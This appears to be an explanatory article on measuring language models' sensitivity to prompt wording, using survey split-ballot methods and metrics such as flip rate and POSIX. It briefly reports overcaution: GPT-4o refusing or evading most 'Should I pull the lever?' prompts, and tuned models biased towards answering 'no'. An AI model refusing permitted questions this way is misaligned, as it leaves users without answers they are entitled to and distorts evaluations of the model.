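# Measuring whether instruction tuning makes language models less sensitive to wording

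## Instruction tuning and the wordings that should not matter

Almost any request can be worded in several ways, and a large language model's answer sometimes depends on which wording the user picks. *Wording sensitivity* is how much the answers change when the wording changes but the request stays the same. Language models generate text by predicting how it continues, and *instruction tuning* trains them to carry out requests. This training should reduce wording sensitivity, because a model that responds to what the user wants should give the same answer to different wordings of the same request. Researchers have tested whether it does, partly with methods first developed for surveys of people.

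A small experiment from March 2026 shows how large the effect can be. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley problem to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, 100 times in each of several wordings. (A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it kills one.) Three of the wordings gave these results:

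- The prompt mentions the problem by name and asks "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered Yes 14% of the time.
- The prompt describes the scenario in full and asks the same question. Yes, 100%.
- The prompt mentions the problem by name and asks "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Yes, 99%.

The model answered Yes to the first prompt in 14% of cases and No in 17%. In the remaining 69%, it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich's explanation is that "Should I" sounds like a request for advice and triggers safety behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the second wording also used "Should I" and got a Yes every time. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had answered Yes to the first prompt in 30% of cases, so wording is not the only thing that affects the result.

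### From a prompt to an answer

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. It cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and everything generated so far. Every character of the prompt therefore enters the calculation. For a base model, some sensitivity to wording is correct, because wording is evidence about the kind of document the text comes from. A carelessly typed question, for example, is more likely to come from a forum where the answers are careless too.

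*Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. The *temperature* $T$ sets how random the draw is. Low temperatures favour the likeliest token, and at the limit of zero the program always takes it. Temperature therefore affects measurements of sensitivity to wording. Suppose one phrasing gives Yes a probability of 0.55 and No 0.45, and a paraphrase reverses the two. At temperature 1, a thousand draws from each would give about 550 Yes answers for the first phrasing and 450 for the second, though a single draw from each might well give the same answer. At temperature 0.5 the counts would be about 600 and 400, and at zero the model would always answer Yes to the first and No to the second. Himmelreich dealt with the randomness by repeating each request. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed it by decoding deterministically,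 so a changed answer had to come from the changed wording.

### What the tuning trains on

Instruction tuning continues the training of a base model on requests paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used templates to rewrite more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions, then tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on them to produce FLAN. On kinds of task left out of the tuning, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt. Sanh and colleagues built T0 with a similar method in the same year.

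Instruction tuning still uses next-token prediction to raise the probability of the good response given the request. If several templates for one task all lead to the same response, training somewhat encourages the model to learn what the templates have in common. But this standard objective never compares two wordings, so any insensitivity to wording is a hoped-for by-product.

In *preference training*, the model produces whole responses, people or an automatic grader compare them, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They first trained a model on responses that people had written, then trained a second model to predict people's rankings of outputs, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. Their stated aim was a model that follows the user's intent,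 and the developers of most later chatbots adopted it. Preference training can also teach manners, caution and refusals, which may explain a reply like GPT-4o's to "Should I pull the lever?" Instruction tuning and preference training together make up *post-training*, and a model that has been through it is a *tuned model*, often released with "instruct" or "chat" in its name.

Instruction tuning might teach a model the templates instead of the intent behind them. Jiuding Sun, Chantal Shaib and Byron Wallace tested this in *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) by asking graduate students to write new instructions for familiar kinds of task. In one example, a multiple-choice question asks which word describes liquids in a desert. The model correctly chose "meager" when given an instruction from the training set, but chose "rainbow" when given a new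 instruction asking for the same thing. Across five tuned models, the new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points.

Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, found much bigger drops from a phrase that doesn't change the task. They added "without generating unrelated text" to instructions for models tuned on FLAN's templates, then varied the adjective and the noun. FLAN-UL2, the largest model they tried, scored 53.1% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) with the standard instruction. When the noun was "questions", the score fell by 35.1 points on average. That leaves 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably often stopped returning a usable option. The word "questions" is common in FLAN's templates, and Suzuki and colleagues interpret the drop as overfitting to those templates.

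### Which rewordings should leave the answer alone

Everything so far has relied on a notion of "the same request". Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, call two prompts intent-aligned if their designer meant them to draw responses to the same underlying goal, intent or meaning. For a perfectly insensitive model they then expect

$$P(y \mid x_1) \approx P(y \mid x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two prompts and $y$ is a response to either. This is a demanding ideal, because it covers the model's confidence as well as its choice. Faghih and colleagues relied on readers instead of designers. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs of questions by whether they "ask the exact same thing", and agreed with the automatic filter between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

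An *intent-preserving rewording* changes how a request is worded but not what it asks for or what counts as a good answer. One practical check is whether a good answer to one version is still good for the other.

A typo usually preserves the intent of a question, because a reader can see what the writer meant. Chatterjee and colleagues made typos by picking one, two, four or eight tokens of a question at random and inserting, dropping, swapping or replacing a letter in each. Random edits like these can change the meaning, as when swapping two adjacent letters turns "causal" into "casual", so a set of them preserves intent on the whole but not in every case.

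Changing an answer label, say from A to 1, also passes, if one compares the options and ignores the symbols. (The formula above, taken literally, fails here because "A" is no longer a valid response when the options are 1 and 2.) Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even this small change could overturn a study's conclusions. They gave Llama 2 chat, an early tuned model from Meta, 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer. This reversed almost all the preferences computed from its choices, such as whether to spare the old or the young.

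Paraphrases cover a wider range of changes. Faghih and colleagues had a model reorder clauses, substitute synonyms or adopt a tone such as formal or inquisitive, and discarded any result that an automatic check found to differ in meaning. Their material was factual questions and mathematics, where tone does not change the correct answer. In other requests, tone might be part of what is being asked for. Someone who asks casually for a note to a neighbour, for example, may want a casual note.

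The hardest case is a pair like "Should the government forbid this?" and "Should the government not allow this?" The two are logically equivalent, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and people are known to answer such pairs differently. Whether a model should do the same depends on its job. A model standing in for survey respondents may be right to reproduce their reaction to the tone, but a model judging the policy should give the same answer to both questions. Results for such pairs should therefore be reported separately from those for typos and labels.

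Mirrored questions, where consistency requires opposite answers, raise a related difficulty. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One version asks, "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and the other asks, "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Answering No to both is incoherent, but the tested models tended to do so. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), the study behind the article, found a bias towards "no" in most of the models and none in people. It compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the bias to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. "Approve" and "oppose" are not strict opposites in this way, since a person can do neither.

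By the same check, only two of the three trolley wordings match. Describing the scenario instead of naming it preserves the intent, at least for a model that knows the problem. Asking "Is it morally permissible?" changes the intent, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent, which seems too generous. When asked about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered Yes at most 7% of the time to "Should I" wordings and 92% of the time to the "permissible" wording. Those answers form a consistent moral position, but probably by accident, since the same model answered Yes to the trolley question even after Himmelreich had reversed what Yes and No meant.

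### Changes that should change the answer

A model should respond to changes in wording that change the task. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) studies models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. One of the training instructions asked only whether the passage answers the query. A stricter one required the label "Irrelevant" for any passage that touches on the topic without really answering the query. A model following these instructions could reasonably give different labels to a passage that half answers the query. To measure sensitivity, Choi used a separate set of ten paraphrases, screened by hand to ensure that none added a requirement.

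Requests about form work the same way. "Answer in one sentence" should shorten the answer without changing the facts. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests this distinction by pairing the same input with three standard and three non-standard instruction lines. A model that gives its usual answer under all six lines looks perfectly stable but fails to follow the three non-standard ones. A model can also follow an instruction but change its answer more than the instruction requires, making it worse. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), small constraints that ruled out particular tokens cut the quality of tuned models' answers by 17% to 48%, while the effects on their base versions were small and noisy.

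So a low sensitivity score means little by itself. A program that prints "Relevant" whatever the prompt would get a perfect one.

### Reduced, moved or hidden

If a tuned model changes its answers less than its base model does when someone rewords the questions, the simplest explanation is that tuning reduced the sensitivity. If so, the improvement should appear across different kinds of rewording and different ways of reading the answer. Choi's experiment offers some support, since tuning on a single task cut the spread of scores across paraphrases by 54% to 71% in two small models. However, those models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiment measured the effect of an extra round of training and can't tell us what the original tuning did.

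Tuning may instead have moved the sensitivity to other kinds of wording change. Chatterjee and colleagues compared Llama 2 with its chat version, using an index that rises as a model's response probabilities shift between wordings. With tuning, the index fell from 1.12 to 0.81 for changes of template on multiple-choice questions, but rose from 0.25 to 0.66 for paraphrases of open-ended requests. An experimenter who tested only one of these changes would have missed half the result and possibly drawn the wrong conclusion.

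Tuning may instead have hidden the influence of wording. If a model gives one answer a probability very close to 1, a state called *saturation*, wording can barely change that probability. A change in wording that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise 0.999 only to 0.9996, which is too small a difference to show up in a count of answers. The influence can reappear on a question where the model is less certain. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed a test to tell saturation from real robustness and ran it on ten recent models. All ten are tuned models, so the test can detect hidden influence but cannot show that tuning hid it.

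The difference between these findings matters to users because it determines whether they can trust an answer without rephrasing the question a few times. GPT-4.1 answered 38% of one set of short factual questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25% correctly in every wording that Faghih and colleagues tried. They point out that people's phrasing varies with their dialect and command of the language, so sensitivity to wording may affect some users more than others.

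Sensitivity to wording matters at least as much to anyone who infers a model's values or safety from its answers. Huang notes that safety evaluations often rely on a single yes-or-no answer, which evaluators take as the model's judgment. Himmelreich's trolley experiment tested one such inference. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), had asked only "Should I pull the lever?" and got Yes from GPT-4o 41.5% of the time, against 99.2% from o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering. They took the gap as evidence that reasoning makes a model more inclined to sacrifice one person for several. With Himmelreich's other two wordings, GPT-4o answered Yes at least 99% of the time, and the gap on the trolley problem disappeared.

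## The split ballot and what changes when the respondent is a model

Pollsters faced the problem in Himmelreich's trolley experiment long before chatbots existed. If you ask a question in only one wording, you can't tell from the resulting percentage how much of it comes from the wording. Their remedy is the *split ballot*, an experiment that gives two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of a sample and compares the answers. George Gallup, founder of the Gallup polling company, routinely included such tests.

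### How a split ballot works

Donald Rugg published the classic split-ballot example in 1941. Half of his respondents heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard "forbid" instead of "allow". Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

To run such a test, a pollster writes two forms of a question that differ in one respect, keeps the rest of the questionnaire the same, and randomly assigns each respondent one form. Frankovic notes that Rugg's interviewers could have alternated the forms or flipped a coin. Today a computer can make the assignment. The two halves then hold the same mix of opinions, apart from chance differences. The pollster recodes the answers so that they have the same meaning across forms, here by matching a No to "allow" with a Yes to "forbid",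 and compares the two percentages.

The gap has to be larger than luck would produce. The usual yardstick is its standard error,

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each half. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, repeated Rugg's test in a telephone survey of December 1983. Among people who called themselves very certain of their view, 31.3% of 131 would not allow the speeches and 14.3% of 140 would forbid them. The gap is 17.0 points and the standard error is 5.0, so luck is a poor explanation.

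Each person answers only one form, so the pollster learns that the wording changed the total but not whose answers it would have changed. The experiment also doesn't usually reveal which form is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that it tests consistency, not validity. Rugg, for example, could not tell whether 75% or 54% was closer to what Americans really thought.

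### How far people's answers move

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's test in the 1970s, and others took it to West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Krosnick and Schuman found a gap of 18.6 points in their whole 1983 sample, but 10.7 points four months later, when they used a five-point answer scale.

The choice between "forbid" and "not allow" can also make almost no difference. Frankovic cites two tests from the 1989 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In one, 32% would not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% would forbid them. In the other, about a speech by an "admitted communist", the figures were 35% and 34%. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, summarise a meta-analysis of such tests. The average gap was large, but the gap varied so much between tests that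 they would expect some new experiments to show the reverse.

Changing a noun can matter even more. Smith (1987), in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, compared two versions of a General Social Survey question about whether the country spends too little. In 1984, 64.0% of those asked about "assistance to the poor" thought the country spent too little on it, compared with 24.6% of those asked about "welfare". In 1985 the figures were 64.7% and 19.3%. Across all the surveys Smith collected, the average gap was 39 points.

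Answers also depend on what came before. In September 1997, Gallup asked half of a sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, retells the results:

| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
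| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when the two men were compared in first position and by 3 points when they were compared in second, and either lead could have been reported as the finding.

Another problem is that some people evidently agree with whatever statement they hear. In an experiment that Kalton and Schuman describe, 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other respondents heard the reverse, that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, only 43.2% disagreed. Survey researchers call a regular shift like this a *response bias* because it comes from the form of the question and not from the respondent's opinion.

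### Why the wording matters to people

Some of these gaps probably arise because the two forms mean different things to people. Rugg thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to a passage quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Smith tested two explanations of the welfare gap. One was that "welfare" is a code word for race. If so, racial attitudes should predict answers about welfare better than answers about the poor, but they predicted both about equally well. In 1984, the average association, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for the poor.

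The other explanation was that "welfare" makes people think of waste. Smith found that in 1984, people who considered their taxes too high were less likely than others to want more spending on welfare, but more likely to want more spending on the poor. The link between views on taxes and welfare spending was missing in 1985, though it was significant in four of the six surveys Smith checked. This evidence is indirect, since the survey had no questions about government waste. If Smith is right, swapping "welfare" for "assistance to the poor" is not an intent-preserving rewording, because someone can sincerely want more help for poor people and less money for a programme that seems wasteful.

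The gap between "forbid" and "allow" may have less to do with the verbs' meaning than with how people choose an answer. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) attributes it to indifferent people, who want neither to forbid a thing nor to endorse it. They say No to both questions, which counts as favouring the speeches under "forbid" and opposing them under "allow". Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this account. *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (Holleman, 1999) and *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) place the effect at the last step of answering, where people translate similar attitudes into yes or no differently depending on the verb. A language model that simply tends to answer "No" would produce the same gap, whatever it had learned about free speech in training.

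Effort also plays a part. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* reports on 548 experiments in Gallup's telephone surveys, in which people tended to choose the option they heard last. The tendency was strongest when the question was hard to understand, especially among people with little education, and when it came after many others. This suggests that people had stopped working through the options. The same explanation may not apply to models, because fatigue from earlier questions can't arise when a model gets each question in a fresh conversation.

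### Do firm opinions resist wording?

Krosnick and Schuman found no detectable difference in how much wording sways people with firmer and weaker opinions (z = 0.24, p = .82). Pollsters had long assumed that it mostly sways people who have no firm opinion. The study used 27 split ballots run between 1974 and 1984. After the main question, they asked people how strongly they felt, how certain they were or how much the issue mattered to them. Of 31 comparisons between firmer and weaker opinions, 15 went in the direction pollsters expected and 16 went in the other.

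The exception was offering a middle option, such as keeping the penalties for marijuana "about the same", which moved people with weaker opinions 17 points more than people with firmer ones. On speeches against democracy, the 1984 test showed the opposite of the expected pattern, with a gap of 21.7 points among people who felt strongly and none among the rest. That result is awkward for Hippler and Schwarz, although Krosnick and Schuman allow that being indifferent may not be the same as feeling less strongly. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, reopened the question with other measures, including how quickly people answer.

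In one of the 27 experiments, the conclusion about certainty depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Interviewers asked whether America's oil would be used up in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25, and varied which option came first. Putting "used up" last raised its share from 7.8% to 16.7% among people who were very certain, and from 28.7% to 47.0% among the less certain. In percentage points, the effect on the very certain group was about half as large. But the odds of choosing "used up" rose by a factor of 2.4 in that group and 2.2 in the other, so by that measure the very certain were no less affected by the order. Krosnick and Schuman preferred the second kind of comparison because a share near 0% or 100% has less room to change.

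### One model answers both forms

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, adapted the split ballot to language models. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's American Trends Panel and built 2,578 pairs, each made up of an original question and a changed version. Some of the changes were well known from survey research, such as "forbidden" for "not allowed", and others were typos. They put each version to a model at temperature 1 until they had 50 valid answers.

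This design doesn't need random halves when the respondent is a model, because one model can answer both forms in separate conversations without the first answer affecting the second. Krosnick and Schuman could only approximate this by interviewing the same people again months later. The conversations have to be separate because otherwise the first question and its answer would be part of the prompt for the second, and the result would mix a wording effect with an order effect like the one in the Clinton and Gore questions.

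Randomisation is still useful for scheduling the calls. A model's answers to the same prompt can change within days, as GPT-4o's did in the trolley experiment. An experimenter who ran all of form A one week and all of form B the next could mistake that change for a wording effect. Mixing the two forms in random order prevents this.

The percentages also mean something different when the respondent is a model. Rugg's 54% was a share of people, most of whom presumably had a settled answer. When a model answers Yes in 54% of samples, that figure estimates one respondent's probability of saying Yes. Kang stresses that treating a model's probabilities as the distribution of answers in a population is an assumption that an experimenter has to check. So a 21-point gap in a model measures something different from a 21-point gap in a population, even if both come from the same pair of questions.

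### Count questions, not calls

Repeated samples from a model can replace respondents when measuring the effect of wording on a single question, but they can't replace a larger set of questions. Tjuatja and colleagues had 40 pairs that tested "forbid" against "allow". With 50 answers to each form, that makes 4,000 answers per model, but the sample size for a general claim about the two verbs is 40. Collecting more answers improves the estimate of the effect on those 40 questions without showing how the effect would differ on a new one. It can differ a lot between questions, as in the General Social Survey, where the gap was 13 points for marriages and 1 point for a communist's speech.

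Suppose that the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the answers have a probability of about $p$. With $K$ questions and $n$ samples per form, the standard error of the average effect is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

With 40 questions, 50 samples of each wording, $p=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.13$, the standard error is 2.6 points. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would ignore the variation between questions and give 1.6 points. Unlimited sampling would reduce the correct standard error only to 2.1 points, whereas adding 40 more questions would reduce it to 1.8.

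Tjuatja and colleagues therefore computed one change per question and used a t-test to check whether the average change differed from zero. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, instead asked thousands of questions about legal texts once in each of five wordings. Braun compared the wordings with McNemar's test, which excludes questions whose answers stayed the same and checks whether the remaining answers changed more often in one direction than in the other. If sampling alone caused the changes, the two directions should be about equally common.

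Kamoen and colleagues faced a similar problem with people after running twelve split ballots on the same pairs of adjectives. They solved it with a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between studies separately from the variation between respondents. Readers rated a text an average of 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was. The standard deviation between studies was 0.81, larger than the effect.

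### The tuned model minus its base model

A wording effect in a tuned model does not show what tuning did, because the base model may have had the same effect or a bigger one. The comparison that answers the question is the wording effect in the tuned model minus the effect in its own base model, on the same questions and the same rewordings. For question $i$, let $p_{i1}$ and $p_{i2}$ be a model's probabilities of giving the same substantive answer under the two forms, and let $w_i=|p_{i1}-p_{i2}|$ be the size of the effect. Then

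$$D=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(w_i^{\text{tuned}}-w_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

A negative $D$ means the tuned model is less sensitive. If a rewording moves the base model from 0.40 to 0.60 and the tuned model from 0.70 to 0.75, that question contributes 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15. The standard error of $D$ is the standard deviation of these $K$ contributions divided by $\sqrt{K}$. Both models answer the same questions, so a question that is sensitive to wording in both adds little to the uncertainty.

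The formula uses absolute sizes because signed effects can mislead. If a rewording raises a probability by 0.10 in the base model and lowers it by 0.10 in the tuned model, subtracting the signed effects gives −0.20, which looks like a large drop in sensitivity even though the two models are equally sensitive. Signed effects can also cancel across questions. If a model's answers rose on half the questions and fell by the same amount on the other half, its average change would be zero. Tjuatja and colleagues averaged signed changes, which suited their purpose of testing whether models shift in the same direction as people.

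### The noise floor

When differences are measured by absolute size, random variation no longer cancels out. Two batches of 50 answers to the same prompt will rarely contain the same number of Yeses, and the absolute difference between them can't be negative. The *noise floor* is the absolute difference to expect from random sampling alone when the wording has no effect.

It is easy to work out. The share of Yeses in $n$ samples has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so the difference between two independent shares has variance $2p(1-p)/n$. When the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times their standard deviation. Multiplying these out gives

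$$E\,|\hat p_1-\hat p_2|\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

where the hats mark shares estimated from samples. The floor is highest for an evenly divided answer and falls as the answer becomes firmer:

| Probability of the answer | Floor with 50 samples per form | Floor with 500 samples per form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| 0.98 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

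If a base model gives each answer a probability of 0.50, a tuned version gives it 0.98, and rewording affects neither, an experiment with 50 samples per form will still show an average effect of about 0.08 in the base model and 0.02 in the tuned one. $D$ would be −0.06, and tuning would appear to have removed three quarters of the base model's sensitivity to wording, when it had none. Adding questions makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the same bias remains in every question. The tuned model's firm answers are realistic. When Kang tested a small tuned Qwen model, its answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions.

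Subtracting the floor from the measured effect overcorrects when the effect is real. If a rewording moves a probability from 0.40 to 0.60, the average absolute difference with 50 samples is still about 0.20, because sampling error raises some estimates by about as much as it lowers others. Subtracting the floor of 0.08 would leave only 0.12.

Squared differences avoid this, since sampling noise adds a known amount to them whether or not there is a real effect. For each question, compute

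$$\hat s_i=(\hat p_{i1}-\hat p_{i2})^2-\frac{\hat p_{i1}(1-\hat p_{i1})}{n-1}-\frac{\hat p_{i2}(1-\hat p_{i2})}{n-1}$$

On average, $\hat s_i$ equals the true squared effect, which is zero for both models in the imaginary experiment and 0.04, the square of 0.20, for the shift from 0.40 to 0.60. Some individual values will be negative, and they have to stay in the average because setting them to zero would bring back the bias. Averaging $\hat s_i$ over the questions for each model and taking the square root (or zero if the average is negative) gives a figure in ordinary units. The result to report is the tuned model's figure minus the base model's. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions gives a margin of error.

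A more direct check is to draw a second batch of answers to the original wording, mixed in with the other calls, and compare it with the first. Any difference between the two can't come from the wording. The check also works for other measures of sensitivity, including ones with no convenient formula.

Signed averages avoid the upward bias, but significance tests on them can detect effects more easily in the tuned model. Suppose that a rewording lowers a probability by 0.02 on each of 40 questions, with 50 samples per form. If the probabilities start at 0.50, the average change is 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is too small to rule out chance. If they start at 0.98, it is 3.7 standard errors. Counting significant results could therefore make a tuned model look more sensitive than its base model when both moved by the same amount.

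None of these corrections removes the effect of saturation, which makes the same influence look smaller when the model's answer is firm, no matter how many samples the experimenter draws.

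## Numbers that summarise a model's sensitivity

A split ballot compares two wordings, but studies of language models often try ten or more on hundreds of questions. Researchers then have to reduce a grid of answers to one number per model. They use several such numbers, and tuning can make a model more sensitive by one and less sensitive by another.

### Gaps between scores

One approach is to compute the model's accuracy separately for each wording and see how far it moves. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define the *performance spread* as the gap between the best and worst wording:

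$$\text{spread}=\max_v A_v-\min_v A_v$$

where $A_v$ is the accuracy with wording $v$. They changed only the layout of the prompt, such as the capitals, spaces and punctuation around labels like "Passage" and "Answer". With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The spread depends only on the best and worst wordings, so it tends to grow as researchers try more of them. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the expected spread is about 3.1 standard deviations with 10 wordings and 5.0 with 100. Sclar and colleagues therefore call their ten-layout figures a lower bound. Their median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 came from 320 layouts, so GPT-3.5 was probably a good deal less sensitive than the comparison with 7.5 suggests.

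Chance also widens the spread. If a model gets half of all questions right whatever the wording, and each of ten wordings is tested on its own random sample of 100 questions, the expected spread is still about 15 points.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) avoids the spread because a single odd wording can determine it, and uses the standard deviation of the scores instead. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) does the same with accuracy. For $V$ wordings with average accuracy $\bar A$, the usual formula is

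$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V-1}\sum_{v=1}^{V}(A_v-\bar A)^2}$$

This measure uses every wording and doesn't grow just because more wordings are tested. But it still depends only on total scores, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

### Answers that change

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions in two wordings, with these results:

| | Right with wording 2 | Wrong with wording 2 |
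|---|---|---|
| **Right with wording 1** | 50 | 20 |
| **Wrong with wording 1** | 20 | 10 |

Accuracy is 70% with either wording, so the spread and the standard deviation are both zero, even though the rewording made 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right.

In practice, accuracy can change little even when many individual answers change. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rescored a set of English multiple-choice questions with a method designed to remove the effect of phrasing. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, but about a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong (102 became right and 149 became wrong). Faghih and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's result on the original wording of each question with its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, accuracy differed by half a point, but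 the results differed on 16.5% of the questions.

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes. With two wordings there is only one way to count it. With more, the definition matters. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, put questions about chest X-rays to models that read both images and text, and counted a flip if any paraphrase drew a different answer from the original question:

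$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[a_{iv}\neq a_{i0}\ \text{for some } v\right]$$

Here $a_{i0}$ is the answer to the original wording of question $i$, $a_{iv}$ is the answer to paraphrase $v$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Like the spread, this version of the flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the flip rate would be 5% with one paraphrase, 23% with five and 64% with twenty.

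Comparing all pairs of wordings avoids that problem. *Flip-Flop Consistency* computes the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get the same answer:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{c} n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

where $n_{ic}$ is the number of wordings of question $i$ that draw answer $c$. If 11 of 12 wordings draw the same answer, the chance of disagreement, $1-P_i$, is 0.17, whereas the any-paraphrase rule would simply record a flip. The choice may not matter much for ranking models. On a sample of 500 questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a correlation of 0.94 between the two kinds of rate, and the models came out in the same order.

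A flip rate counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, raise this problem for models that change their answers when a user pushes back. The same problem arises when a prompt is reworded, so it helps to report the two directions separately, as Faghih and colleagues do.

A model can also have a low flip rate because it doesn't use the input. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two medical models and found that the larger flipped on 9.4% of questions and the smaller on 18.2%. When they replaced the X-rays with plain grey images, the larger model gave the same answer as before on 85.0% of questions and the smaller on 66.4%. The larger model's consistency therefore seems to have come partly from answering without using the X-ray.

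Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measure changes in the quality of the answer. For each question they average the difference in quality over all pairs of wordings:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{\binom{V}{2}}\sum_{u<v}\left|Y_{iu}-Y_{iv}\right|$$

$Y_{iv}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grade between 0 and 1 when a task has no single right answer. The ProSA score is the average of $S_i$ over all questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the score equals the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question lead to different results. A question the model gets right in 11 of 12 wordings has an $S_i$ of 0.17, and one it gets right in 6 of 12 has an $S_i$ of 0.55. In the example with 100 questions, the ProSA score is 0.40.

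The ProSA score doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording and a model that gives a new wrong answer each time would both score zero, though the second is more sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues make the same objection to accuracy-based measures in general.

### How far the probabilities move

POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, doesn't need to know which answer is right. For one question with wordings $x_1,\dots,x_V$, let $y_v$ be the model's response to $x_v$ and $L_v$ the number of tokens in that response. Then

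$$\psi=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{L_v}\left|\ln\frac{P(y_v\mid x_u)}{P(y_v\mid x_v)}\right|$$

Each term compares the probability of the model's response to one wording with the probability of the same response after another wording. Taking the logarithm of their ratio makes a doubling and a halving count equally, and dividing by the response's length puts short and long responses on the same scale. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all questions.

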